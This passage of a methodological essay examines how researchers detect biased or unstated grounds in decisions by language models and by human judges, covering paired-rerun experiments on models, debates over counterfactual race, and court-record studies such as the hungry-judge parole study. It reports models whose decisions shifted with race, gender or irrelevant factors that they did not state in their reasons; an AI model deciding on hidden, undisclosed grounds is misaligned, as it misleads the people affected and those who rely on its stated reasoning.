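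Most of the other significant effects were also below about 13%, and their direction often depended on the model. Mistral NeMo gave sentences about 10% longer when the defendant in the file had been under pretrial restrictions such as detention, whereas a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 gave sentences about 4% shorter. The largest effect was in LFM 7B, a small American model, which gave sentences about 40% shorter when the judge in the file had no savings instead of a million yuan.

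Hu and colleagues tested 96 factor values per model and counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, so chance alone would produce about ten false alarms per model. At a temperature of zero, each model had between 12 and 39 significant results, and for 14 of the 15 models the count was too high to be luck. This shows that the models respond to some of these factors, but any one result could still be a false alarm. The effect of gender on Gemini 1.5 Flash is less likely than most to be one, because chance would produce such a result less than one time in a thousand.

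The JudiFair results also show that random variation can be mistaken for the influence of a changed fact. Hu and colleagues report an "inconsistency" score, the share of judgments in which the model's output changed when a factor changed. For Phi 4 it was 17% at a temperature of zero and 77% at a temperature of 1. The edits to the files were the same at both settings, so most of the increase must have come from random sampling. The number of factors with a significant effect on Phi 4 fell from 39 to 12, as would be expected if noise were hiding real effects. Even the 17% cannot all be attributed to the factors, because a temperature of zero does not remove all the variation, as the split appeals showed, and the researchers did not rerun unaltered files to measure what remained.

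The experiment applies only the influence test. To save text, Hu and colleagues told the models to return the charge, the verdict, and the type and length of sentence, with no explanation. A factor that changed the sentence was operative, but the experiment cannot show whether the model would have disclosed it. A model that has to write an opinion might also decide differently.

Most of the 16 models were small or mid-sized and did not reason at length before answering. Newer models were no less biased than older ones, but all 16 came out between January 2024 and January 2025, too short a period to support a prediction about current models. The results also do not describe Chinese judges. The models' sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average, and were usually much harsher. Some of the factors, such as the judge's savings or sexual orientation, do not appear in real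 judgments.

### Stated grounds that may not have mattered

A paired rerun can also expose a ground that was cited but made no difference, the opposite of an unstated ground. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, looked for such grounds by changing the law and leaving the facts alone. In one task, they gave models the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether they showed a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Then they asked the same question about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. They required the models to name the law they relied on, and the models did so in 80% to 100% of responses to the Article 8 version.

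Swapping the articles changed between 31.0% and 58.6% of verdicts, depending on the model. To measure the noise floor, Sadhu and colleagues reworded the Article 8 question without changing its meaning, which changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. They also replaced the second article with a placeholder that had no legal standing. Another test used only cases in which the correct verdicts under the two articles differed. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed under each condition for the five models tested under all four.

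| Model | Question reworded | Article swapped | Placeholder article | Swapped, correct verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.8 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.8 | 31.0 | 51.7 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 58.6 | 46.4 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 40.7 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.7 | 36.7 | 10.0 | 43.3 |

Every model changed its verdict more often when the article changed than when only the wording changed, so the article probably had some influence. But for both Qwen models, a meaningless placeholder changed more verdicts than a real article did. Sadhu and colleagues accept that this result leaves the interpretation unsettled.

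A swap also changes the legal question, which makes these flips harder to interpret than those in the bail example. A model that keeps its verdict may have ignored the article, or it may have concluded correctly that the facts violate both articles or neither. The last column of the table removes that ambiguity, because a model that always applied the law correctly would change its verdict every time. No model came close to doing so.

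Even so, a low figure in that column may reflect poor legal judgment rather than a failure to take the article into account. Suppose a model applies each article but reaches the right verdict only 70% of the time, with independent errors. Its two verdicts will differ when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. Three of the five models are within ten points of 58%. Llama 3 8B is far lower, at 21.4%, and seems to have given the same verdict on most files whichever article the question named.

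In a separate task using excerpts from US court decisions, Sadhu and colleagues made a smaller edit, replacing only the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe". They then asked the models to choose the correct holding from five options. The choice changed in 0% to 21.7% of cases. The name evidently had little effect on the choice, but the models may still have used the precedent itself, since the surrounding text may have described what it decided.

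All of these percentages come from about 30 cases per model. Qwen3 14B changed four verdicts when the question was reworded and nine when the article was swapped. The sample is also too small to rank the models. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate of change under the swap and Qwen3 14B the lowest. In ten cases only the Llama model changed its verdict, and in two only the Qwen model did. By an exact McNemar's test, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.9% of the time if the models were equally sensitive. That would pass the usual 5% threshold for a single comparison, but the researchers made 15 comparisons on this task, which lowers the threshold to about 0.3%.

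The largest model tested, Llama 3.3 70B, changed 40.0% of its verdicts when the articles were swapped, within the range of the smaller models. A single larger model provides little evidence, and this one is still far from the frontier. The human rights facts came from real cases, but the experiment did not test whether the judges' own verdicts depended on the articles they cited.

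## Whether the two versions differ in only one respect

When Sadhu and colleagues swapped one article of the human rights convention for another, they changed the legal question as well. Edits to facts about a person can also change more than the researcher intended. The common description of a paired rerun as an identical case with one variable changed is fair if the variable is a loan applicant's debt-to-income ratio, but it is hard to say what it means if the variable is a defendant's race.

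Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether race affects the bail decision. The man's file doesn't state his race, so the researcher changes his surname. According to *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025), about 90% of Americans named Washington are Black, and 98% of those named Yoder are white. But Yoder is a common name among the Amish and Mennonites, so replacing Washington with Yoder changes the man's likely religion too. Changing his first name could also change his apparent age and class, because first names go in and out of fashion and some are more common in richer families. If the decision changes, the researcher can't tell which of these differences the model responded to.

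Models do draw such inferences. Arcuschin and colleagues quote Grok 4.1 Fast guessing university applicants' heritage from their surnames, schools and essay themes, although nobody had asked it to consider diversity.

The researcher could instead state the man's race in the file. This removes the ambiguity, but if files in that court never mention race, the extra line may reveal what the researcher is testing. How much such a detail stands out depends on the records. Chinese judgments often give the defendant's sex, so Hu and colleagues could change it within an ordinary sentence, but they had to add sexual orientation, which the judgments don't normally mention. Some of the edits that Arcuschin and colleagues tested produced phrases such as "male Director of Information Technology", which few real résumés would contain.

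Researchers can also add a fact that blocks the unwanted inference. *Audit experiments of racial discrimination and the importance of symmetry* discusses experiments in which researchers email legislators under names that suggest a Black or a white sender. Legislators may guess the sender's party from the name, so the researchers state the same party in every email. But legislators can see the name before they open the email, and the party only afterward. A model receives the whole file at once, so this problem does not arise, but an added fact may still mean different things next to different names.

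### Kohler-Hausmann's objection

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that no amount of care would produce two cases that differ only in race. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white makeup to see how New Yorkers would treat him. In outline, the argument is:

1. A causal effect compares the same person or thing under two conditions, so it must be possible to change one feature and leave the rest alone.
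2. Race is a social category made up of a history and a set of meanings. Skin color and names are only its signs.
3. Those signs affect what the other facts about a person mean to whoever is deciding.
4. So two files with the same entries but different races do not describe otherwise identical people.
5. Therefore no experiment isolates the effect of race alone, and discrimination cannot be defined as that effect.

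Statisticians had already raised a simpler difficulty. Nobody can assign a person a new race just before a decision, and a lifetime of being one race has affected almost everything else about that person. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed instead varying the race that the decision-maker perceives. Kohler-Hausmann replies that this only moves the problem, because the decision-maker must now be able to picture the same candidate as Black and as white with nothing else altered.

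Kohler-Hausmann's main example is a high school diploma. If a researcher lists one on both a Black applicant's and a white applicant's résumé, an employer who knows about segregated and neglected schools may value the two diplomas differently. The researcher could give the Black applicant a diploma from a mostly white school, but that might prompt other assumptions. Test scores don't help, because the environments that develop the tested abilities also differ by race. Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu later developed the point in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*. They argue that perceiving someone's race is often bound up with perceiving their other relevant features, so trying to separate the effects is a mistake.

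The janitor's loan application may be an example, since Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same high income as a sign of fraud under one racial label and as a strength under the other.

A researcher can still establish that changing the name changes the decision, because the influence test only requires the rest of the file to stay the same. The objection is to calling that result "the effect of race". Kohler-Hausmann herself accepts that experiments with matched applicants can provide evidence of discrimination. She thinks they do so because most people agree that applicants with matching credentials deserve the same treatment, whatever their race, and not because the experimenter has isolated race.

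### Changing one stick in the bundle

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, had proposed a way around the problem three years earlier. They also reject the idea of race as a single fixed trait and treat it as a bundle of elements, such as name, dialect, neighborhood and skin tone, some of which a researcher can change or compare separately. One design exposes decision-makers to a racial cue, as a paired rerun does, and the other compares members of the same group who differ in one element. In later lecture slides, Wasow and Sen call the approach a "partial solution".

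Kohler-Hausmann answers them in a footnote. The image of a bundle suggests that changing one stick leaves the others as they were. But if a racial category gets its meaning from how its parts fit together, the effect of each part depends on the rest.

With a model, a researcher can test whether the name and the neighborhood interact by changing each separately and then both together. Suppose the name alone raises the detention rate by three percentage points, the neighborhood alone raises it by two, and both together raise it by nine. The two then interact, because their combined effect is four points larger than the sum of their separate effects. Sen and Wasow would still be right that each edit has an effect, and Kohler-Hausmann would be right that neither edit measures race.

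*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* addresses both proposals and treats what the experimenter changes as a signal. Whether it counts as a signal of *race* depends partly on facts about society and on values. A researcher can avoid much of this dispute by reporting the effect of the edit itself, for example that changing "Yoder" to "Washington" raised detention by three points.

### Six versions of gender

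The choice of signal affects the results. In the hiring task, Arcuschin and colleagues tested six ways of signaling gender, using edits that swapped pronouns, changed first names ("Neil" to "Neila") or added explicit markers. For Claude Sonnet 4, four of the six showed an unverbalized effect in favor of women, ranging from 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points. The researchers excluded the other two because the model cited gender too often. For Gemma 3 27B, one showed an effect of 5.0 points, and the researchers reported no significant effect for the other five.

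Some of this variation is probably chance. A real effect of three points, which is smaller than the test could reliably detect, would often pass the test with one version and fail it with another. But the two exclusions for Claude Sonnet 4 mean the model's use of gender counted as disclosed under some versions and unstated under others. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the signal as well as the model.

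The edits for race raise similar questions. One added membership of Alpha Phi Alpha, a historically Black fraternity, which also suggests that the applicant is a man who went to college. Another turned a résumé from Geoffrey Sullivan into one version from Keisha Sullivan and one from Emily Sullivan. These two versions match in gender, but comparing them shows only how the model treats women with that résumé.

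Spanish fluency is a skill, but it also suggests an ethnic background. To separate the two, Arcuschin and colleagues ran 200 pairs for each of four languages on four models. Spanish raised the share of applicants chosen for interview by 3.5 to 5.0 percentage points, while the effect of French ranged from −0.5 to 2.0 and that of German from −2.5 to 1.0. Mandarin had an effect of 5.5 points on one model and much less on the others. The researchers think this pattern suggests an ethnic or cultural component. However, Spanish may simply be more useful to an American employer than French or German, and none of the results was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers had originally found the effect in QwQ-32B, which was not among the four models.

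### Filtering out the worst edits

Arcuschin and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.2, to look for edits that changed too much. It rated up to 100 pairs per concept from 1 (not a valid comparison) to 5 (only the concept changed), and they dropped any concept for which fewer than 75% of pairs scored 4 or 5. This removed 235 of 556 concepts, including 65% of the hiring concepts.

Many of the discarded edits had obvious faults. An edit meant to vary the prestige of an applicant's school replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. Another edit made applicants look older by giving them jobs going back twenty years, which also made them more experienced. Shortening a résumé also removed accomplishments. By contrast, an edit that changed a debt-to-income ratio from 39.6% to 12.4% passed easily.

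One of the researchers rated 75 pairs by hand, and the model's score was within one point of the researcher's for 80% of them. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a one-point difference, between a 3 and a 4, decides whether a pair is acceptable.

The filter's instructions also show how hard it is to avoid Kohler-Hausmann's question. GPT-5.2 was instructed to accept any change that the concept "directly entailed" and to object only to unrelated changes that might affect the decision. But someone has to decide what a concept entails. A long work history could be seen as unrelated to age or as a normal part of being older. Giving a 55-year-old applicant a three-year career would isolate age more cleanly, but an employer would wonder why the career was so short.

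In JudiFair, the law can prevent the two versions from differing only in occupation. The main Chinese offense of accepting bribes applies to state officials, so changing an official into a farmer would also change the offense the file describes, or leave no offense. Hu and colleagues sensibly left out bribery when they varied occupation, but this changes the estimand. The result covers only offenses where occupation has no legal role, so a researcher comparing it with real sentences would have to drop the same offenses from the court records.

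### What court records measure instead

Researchers who use court records usually compare people who differ in several traits at once. Before the judge sees the file, police have already acted on those traits in deciding whom to stop, prosecutors in choosing the charge, and defense lawyers in deciding what to put before the court.

Suppose that prosecutors charge 60% of foreign-born defendants with a felony, but only 40% of local-born defendants who did the same things. Judges detain 50% of local-born defendants charged with a felony and 20% of those facing a lesser charge. For foreign-born defendants, both figures are four percentage points higher. A researcher who edits only the birthplace in these files will find an effect of four points. In the court records, judges will have detained 42% of the foreign-born and 32% of the local-born, a gap of ten points.

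Both numbers are right. Four points come from the judges' response to the birthplace in the file, and the other six come from the prosecutors' charging decisions. Those six points are the bracketed term in the earlier equation, the gap that would remain if every file showed a local birthplace. That gap was a distortion to remove in the earlier analysis, but it is also an effect of birthplace on the prosecutors.

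A judge who cites the felony charge has disclosed the ground that accounts for the six points, even though birthplace influenced the charge. Only the other four points could come from birthplace as an unstated ground of the judge's own decision. A model that ignored birthplace but followed the same detention rates for each charge would still produce the six-point gap on these files. It would therefore be a mistake to compare the judges' ten points with the model's zero and conclude that the model had removed a ten-point bias from the judges' decisions.

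Comparing only defendants who face the same charge would recover the four points in this example, but it can fail in real records. If prosecutors charge foreign-born defendants with felonies for milder conduct, judges who notice the milder conduct may detain fewer of them, which would hide some of the bias. *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* discusses a related finding by Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) that the way cases enter police records can distort estimates of racial bias.

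Kohler-Hausmann describes a court dispute over the same issue. The US government accused a North Carolina sheriff's office of discriminating against Latino drivers, and its expert analyzed 20,059 traffic-stop forms. The judge rejected the analysis partly because it did not adjust for factors such as drivers' behavior toward the deputies. But a driver's ethnicity may have influenced the deputy's account of that behavior, so adjusting for the account could remove part of the effect under study. Greiner and Rubin, whom Kohler-Hausmann quotes, acknowledge that their approach depends on a willingness to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

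A researcher can also count some earlier influences but not others. Phenomenal World (2019) describes a method that traces the effect of race along separate paths in a causal diagram, some direct and some through other attributes, and classifies each path as fair or unfair. In the bail example, someone has to judge whether the path through the charge is fair, because this cannot be determined from the data.

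Court records may contain more than one version of race, just as the hiring experiment contained several versions of gender. Williams-Baron and Saperstein, in *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, compared several measures of race in a long-running American survey, including how people identified themselves and how others classified them, and found that the choice of measure could change the conclusions. The race a police officer enters on an arrest form may not match what the defendant would have written.

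### Factors that only one decision-maker has

Some influences on a judge have no equivalent in a model, and some influences on a model have none in a judge.

| Factor | For a judge | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger and fatigue | Vary during the day | None |
| Memory of earlier cases | Carries over to the next case | None in a fresh session |
| Defendant's manner in court | Visible at a hearing | Missing from a text file |
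| Temperature setting | None | Changes how random the answers are |
| Wording of the prompt | No close equivalent | Can change the decision |
| Order of the answer options | No close equivalent | Can change the decision |

The last two rows have loose parallels in court, because a lawyer's phrasing or the order of the arguments may influence a judge. But a judge doesn't receive new instructions with each case. Hu and colleagues began their instructions by telling the model to ignore its identity as an AI and act as a judge proficient in Chinese law.

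Any of these factors could be an unstated ground. A judge is unlikely to write that a late lunch was a reason for jailing a defendant, and a model is unlikely to write that it chose detention because that option came first. A comparison limited to shared factors, such as the defendant's race, would miss these influences. A model could therefore match judges on every shared factor and still have more or fewer unstated grounds than they do.

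Researchers can't fill the gap by describing the missing factor in the prompt. If they tell a model that it has not eaten since breakfast, they measure its response to a sentence about hunger. The same applies when Hu and colleagues change the judge's age. In JudiFair, the same model decides both versions after reading different descriptions of the judge, whereas in court records a 35-year-old judge and a 60-year-old judge are different people with different careers.

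## Inferring what influences judges from court records

Researchers who study judges through court records look for cases that differ in one factor, such as the defendant's birthplace, but are otherwise comparable. The table lists four common designs, from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What the researcher compares | What has to be true | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | Average outcomes of two groups | The groups are alike in everything else that matters | They rarely are |
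| Regression with controls | People with the same recorded characteristics | The record covers everything else that matters | Judges see things that nobody wrote down |
| As-if-random factor | Cases that an accident treated differently, such as an early or late place in the queue | The accident has nothing to do with the merits of the case | Someone arranged the order, or the data are wrong |
| Random assignment to judges | Caseloads of different judges in one court | The court really does assign cases by chance | Staff make exceptions to the rota |

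The designs are ranked by how convincing their comparisons are. Even the strongest, which relies on courts assigning judges at random, may not answer the researcher's question, because birthplaces are not randomly assigned.

### Raw gaps and regressions

*Racial Disparities in Lifer Parole Outcomes* (2021) used transcripts of more than 700 California parole hearings for people serving life sentences and found that commissioners were less likely to grant parole to Black candidates than to white ones. If professional evaluators rate Black candidates as more dangerous and the commissioners follow their reports, part of this gap comes from the evaluators, just as part of the gap in the bail example came from prosecutors.

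Regression tries to compare like with like. If p is the probability of detention in the bail example, a typical model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × foreign + c × missed + d × felony.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of detention. The coefficient b is the difference in log odds between foreign-born and local-born defendants who have the same record of missed dates and face the same type of charge. It measures the influence of birthplace only if those two entries capture every other difference that matters to the judges.

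Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that adjusting for a recorded variable may not remove its full effect if the record measures it only roughly. Suppose a court's database notes whether a defendant has missed any court dates, but not how many. Suppose also that judges ignore birthplace, and detain 40% of defendants who missed one date and 80% of those who missed three. Among defendants marked "missed", half of the foreign-born and a quarter of the local-born missed three dates, and the rest missed one. The judges will then detain 60% of the foreign-born defendants in this group and 50% of the local-born. The regression will treat these defendants as having identical records and attribute the ten-point difference to birthplace.

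### The order of cases at Israeli parole hearings

A prisoner's place in the day's queue should have nothing to do with whether he deserves parole, so if judges treat early and late cases differently, that suggests the order influenced them. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) used this idea in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, which became the most famous study of extraneous influences on judges.

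"Extraneous factors in judicial decisions" analyzes 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days over ten months. Each judge sat with a criminologist and a social worker on one of two parole boards, which together handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Most of the rulings concerned parole, and the rest were on matters such as removing a tracking device. A judge decided between 14 and 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each. A late-morning snack and a lunch break divided the day into three sessions.

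At the start of a session, the judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. All eight judges ruled for prisoners more often at the beginning of their sessions than at the end. The pattern persisted when Danziger and colleagues adjusted for the seriousness of the crime, time served, previous imprisonment and access to a rehabilitation program. They counted postponements as rejections, and almost half of the rejections were postponements.

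Danziger and colleagues treated the order of cases as arbitrary because the judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. The order usually depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the proceedings. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.2, which suggests that favorable rulings take more work.

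The same regression estimated the effect of the prisoner's ethnicity, which was not assigned by chance. The coefficient for Arab prisoners was −0.204, with a standard error of 0.156. If a Jewish prisoner had a 36% chance of a favorable ruling, the 95% confidence interval for an Arab prisoner with the same recorded characteristics would run from about 25% to 38%. The data are therefore compatible with an 11-point disadvantage for Arab prisoners, even before considering what the record left out. Danziger and colleagues went too far in concluding that the judges, all Jewish Israelis, treated prisoners equally regardless of ethnicity.

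### Objections to the parole study

Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decision-making at Cornell, suspected that the judges had ordered their cases without the researchers realizing it, he told *Nature* in an article that Scientific American reprinted as *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011). Later that year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard published a similar critique. They reanalyzed the original data, collected more, and interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge. They reported that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually left prisoners without lawyers until the end of a session. In their data, these prisoners made up about a third of the cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers.

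Differences in legal representation alone cannot explain the whole pattern. Even if every session began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, those success rates would produce a fall of 20 points, far less than 65. But the critics also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first, which would steepen the decline.

Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they adjusted for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, finds the reply inconclusive because they did not report whether the adjustment made the effect smaller, and they knew which prison the prisoners came from on only five of the 50 days.

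Glöckner proposed a different explanation that works even if the cases arrive in random order. He simulated a judge who never tires and decides every case on its merits, but stops for a break when the next case would run past a 60-minute limit. That case becomes the first of the next session. The simulation used 10,000 cases, 36% of them deserving a favorable ruling, with the average durations that Danziger and colleagues reported.

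The judge's success rate for prisoners still fell sharply toward the end of each session, because favorable cases take longer and are less likely to fit into the remaining time. Let F₁(t) be the share of favorable cases that take less than t minutes, and F₀(t) the same share for unfavorable cases. Among the cases that the judge can still start with t minutes left, the favorable share is

0.36 F₁(t) / [0.36 F₁(t) + 0.64 F₀(t)].

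With five minutes left in the session, only 12% of the favorable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavorable ones. Favorable cases therefore make up about 13% of those that would fit, although they are 36% of the whole caseload. The next session is also more likely to open with a favorable case, since the judge has just put one off.

This explanation works only if the judge, or someone helping to run the hearings, has a rough idea of how long the next case will take. A thick file might suggest a long case, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges had no such details in advance. So Glöckner also simulated a judge without foresight. Danziger and colleagues had left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their graph to avoid relying on very small numbers. When Glöckner did the same and made each ruling slightly similar to the previous one, the share of favorable rulings fell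 by about 15 percentage points even without foresight.

He acknowledges that these effects explain a drop of only 15 to 45 points. In his main simulation, the success rate started at about 45%, not 65%, and planning around breaks can't easily explain why judges were so generous first thing in the morning. He still doubts that fatigue accounts for the rest, partly because the reported drop of 1.96 standard deviations is far larger than the effects of mental fatigue in laboratory studies.

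In *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) used the original data to test the fatigue explanation. If granting parole is more tiring than refusing it, a judge who has granted several requests should be less likely to grant the next one. In the pooled data, such a judge was more likely to grant it. When they allowed each judge to tire at a different rate, one of the eight fitted all the theory's predictions, two clearly contradicted it, and the results for the other five were inconclusive. This counts against fatigue as the reason order mattered, but order could still have influenced the rulings in some other way, and the influence test does not require knowing the mechanism.

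### A second sample from the same boards

Two of the original researchers contributed to a later study with new data. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) examines whether parole makes prisoners less likely to return to prison, treating a prisoner's place in the queue as a chance influence on who got parole. In the 804 parole rulings it analyzes, from 2005, 2006 and 2008, the success rate fell from about 60% to about 30% as the session went on, a much smaller drop than in the original study. After adjustment for the judge, the prisoner's record and other factors, each later place in the queue lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, or about 14 points over ten places.

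Meier and colleagues also checked the earlier objections. Of the 12 characteristics they examined, only having a lawyer was clearly related to queue position. Prisoners heard later in a session were less likely to have one, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had said, but the decline remained both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without. If judges were putting off long cases until after the break, cases at the start of a session should have taken longer, but Meier and colleagues found little difference. Leaving out the first three or last three cases of each session reduced the estimated effect but did not eliminate it. They calculated that unrecorded differences between prisoners would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to account for the whole effect.

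The researchers' account of how the queue formed is less reassuring, because it has changed. In 2011, they said that the lawyer's arrival time almost always determined a prisoner's place. By 2025, they were reporting that, according to officials, the prison service had set the order at random, though late vans and lawyers sometimes changed it. About 60% of the prisoners in the new sample had no lawyer, so lawyers' arrival times could not have directly determined most of the places. Outside researchers can't easily check how the order was set, because the team signed an agreement not to distribute the data.

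Queue position probably influenced some of these rulings, but the fall to nearly zero likely exaggerates its effect. The evidence for the smaller effect comes from one country's parole boards and from a team that includes two of the original authors.

### Hungry judges as an argument for AI

Chatziathanasiou found the parole study cited throughout the literature on AI in law, usually to answer the worry that algorithms are biased. Almost any algorithm looks better than a judge who keeps people in prison because of hunger. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for example, argued in 2017 that the worry about algorithms overlooks how biased people are, and mentioned that judges' decisions depend on whether they are hungry and whether the local football team won.

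Chatziathanasiou objects that the argument distorts the choice between judges and algorithms. If Israel had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of this study, it would have taken on new risks without necessarily fixing an existing problem. Exaggerating the faults of courts also damages public trust in them. A German far-right party has cited the study in a call to put judges on a diet so that they would sentence more harshly.

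Chatziathanasiou goes further than Glöckner and concludes that, on the available evidence, there is no hungry judge effect. The second sample is evidence against this conclusion. Even so, the parole study only weakly supports the claim that a model's reasons are no worse than a judge's. The study concerns how much an extraneous factor changed the outcomes of one kind of hearing, but the claim also depends on what the decision-makers wrote.

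### Football results and outdoor temperature

Studying the effects of events outside the courthouse avoids the dispute over who set the order of cases. For example, an asylum hearing scheduled before a football game is played cannot have been scheduled according to the game's result.

Chen and Loecher (2025), in *Mood and the malleability of moral reasoning*, analyzed 1.5 million US judicial decisions from three decades. They compared decisions made the day after the local National Football League team won with those made the day after it lost. Immigration judges granted asylum at a rate 1.4 percentage points higher after a win. Federal district judges imposed prison sentences at a rate 0.6 percentage points lower after a win, but their probation terms were 5% longer.

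These differences measure an influence on judges only if the game affects the outcome through the judge alone. A lawyer who is a fan might also argue better after a win. As evidence against this, Chen and Loecher found the effect on district judges only among those born in the state where they now live, who are more likely to care about the team. In the asylum cases, most of the effect fell on applicants without lawyers, so better arguments by applicants' lawyers can't be the main cause. The game might still have affected the government's lawyers.

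The history of a similar finding is a reason for caution. In *Temperature and Decisions*, Heyes and Saberian (2019) examined about 207,000 US asylum cases from 2000 to 2004. They found that the grant rate fell by 1.07 percentage points, or about 6.5% of its average, for every 10°F increase in outdoor temperature. Their regression controlled for the judge, the applicant's nationality, the city and the time of year. The result also passed sensible checks. For example, the effect almost vanished when they used the weather from the day before or after the case instead.

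In *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, Spamann (2022) found that errors in the data had produced much of the effect. The court in Arlington, Virginia, had been assigned the weather of Arlington, Texas, and six other courts had readings from distant cities. The daytime averages used Greenwich time. Correcting these errors and restricting readings to stations near the courts reduced the estimate to 0.67 points. Restoring the missing cases from 2001 and improving the pollution data brought it to 0.48. Heyes and Saberian had also included the 27% of cases that applicants withdrew or abandoned, in which the judge decided nothing. Without those cases, the estimate was 0.39, with a margin of error that easily included zero.

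Spamann then extended the period to 1990–2019. In about 607,000 decisions, the grant rate was 0.3 percentage points higher for each 10°F increase in temperature, and the data ruled out a decrease as large as the one first reported. Spamann found no sign of a temperature effect in federal criminal sentencing either.

Heyes and Saberian (2022), in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions" and Reply to Spamann*, acknowledged errors but maintained that their main result was essentially unchanged. Their corrected analysis left out Chinese applicants, who made up a quarter of the cases. When Spamann put them back, the estimate fell from 0.97 points to 0.37. Heyes and Saberian justified the exclusion by citing a special rule on coercive population control that in practice applied only to Chinese applicants.

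Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, reviewed the dispute in the style of a judicial opinion and sided with Spamann. If the special rule had left judges little discretion, their grant rates should have varied less for Chinese applicants than for others, but they varied just as widely. Roodman also retested a secondary finding, that hot weather reduced parole grants in California in 2012–15, but it did not hold up in 2016–19. He concluded that the original results most likely resulted from selection, such as journals' preference for positive findings or researchers' choices about which analyses to report.

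Studies elsewhere have had conflicting results. Evans and Siminski (2021) applied similar models to 2.8 million criminal cases in New South Wales and found mostly precise estimates of zero. Roodman cites two other studies, from Texas and India, that found harsher outcomes on hot days. The Texas study found fewer dismissals above 90°F and longer sentences for those convicted.

Temperature was a very good source of chance variation because no judge or lawyer controls it. That protected the study from confounding, but not from data errors or selective reporting. If researchers test many irrelevant factors, the few that appear to matter by chance are the most likely to be published.

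The football result deserves some of the same caution. Chen and Loecher also report that bad weather has the opposite effect of a win, whereas Spamann found little evidence that any kind of weather affected asylum decisions. Still, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, reviewed a wide range of experiments and field studies and concluded that several extraneous factors influence judges.

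### Random assignment to judges

Many courts assign cases to judges by rota or lottery, so over enough cases each judge should receive about the same mixture of defendants. If one judge detains 60% of defendants and another 45%, the difference comes from the judges, apart from chance variation. A researcher can look for departures from the rota or lottery by comparing the recorded characteristics of each judge's defendants, but court staff may still depart from it in ways the record does not show.

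Differences between judges can be very large. Spamann notes that in US asylum cases, the gap in grant rates between judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles is more than 20 percentage points, even after adjusting for the applicant's nationality and other factors. That is many times the reported effect of a football win. But the gap alone doesn't show which ground is responsible, because the judges differ in experience, politics, views of the law and much else, any of which might account for it.

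It is also less obvious how random assignment can help measure discrimination, since it does not make Black and white defendants comparable. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used it in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, a study of New York City. They wanted to compare the release rates of Black and white defendants who posed the same risk of misconduct, meaning missing court or being arrested again. But nobody observes what detained defendants would have done if released.

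Here is a simplified version of the problem, with invented numbers. Judges release 81 of every 100 white defendants, of whom 18 go on to commit misconduct and 63 do not. They release 73 of every 100 Black defendants, of whom 22 commit misconduct and 51 do not. The raw gap in release rates is eight points. To compare defendants who pose the same risk, the researchers need to know how many in each group would have committed misconduct if the judges had released everyone. Call that share μ. Then

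release rate among those who would commit misconduct = (share released who commit misconduct) / μ,

release rate among those who would not = (share released who do not) / (1 − μ).

Suppose μ is 30% for white defendants and 40% for Black defendants. Among those who would commit misconduct, judges release 18/30 = 60% of white defendants and 22/40 = 55% of Black defendants. Among those who would not, the rates are 63/70 = 90% and 51/60 = 85%. Black defendants' release rate is therefore five points lower at either level of risk. The other three points of the raw gap reflect the difference in average risk.

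Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the missing μ. Because all the judges see similar defendants, the lenient judges' cases show what happens when a court releases people whom stricter judges would detain. Suppose that judges who release 70% of white defendants see 18% of those released commit misconduct, judges who release 80% see 22%, and judges who release 90% see 26%. If the trend continues, a judge who released everyone would see 30%. The researchers estimate this trend separately for each race.

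Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City remained when they compared defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They attribute the other third to differences in risk that a simple comparison would miss. They also found evidence of both racial bias and judges using race as a rough guide to risk.

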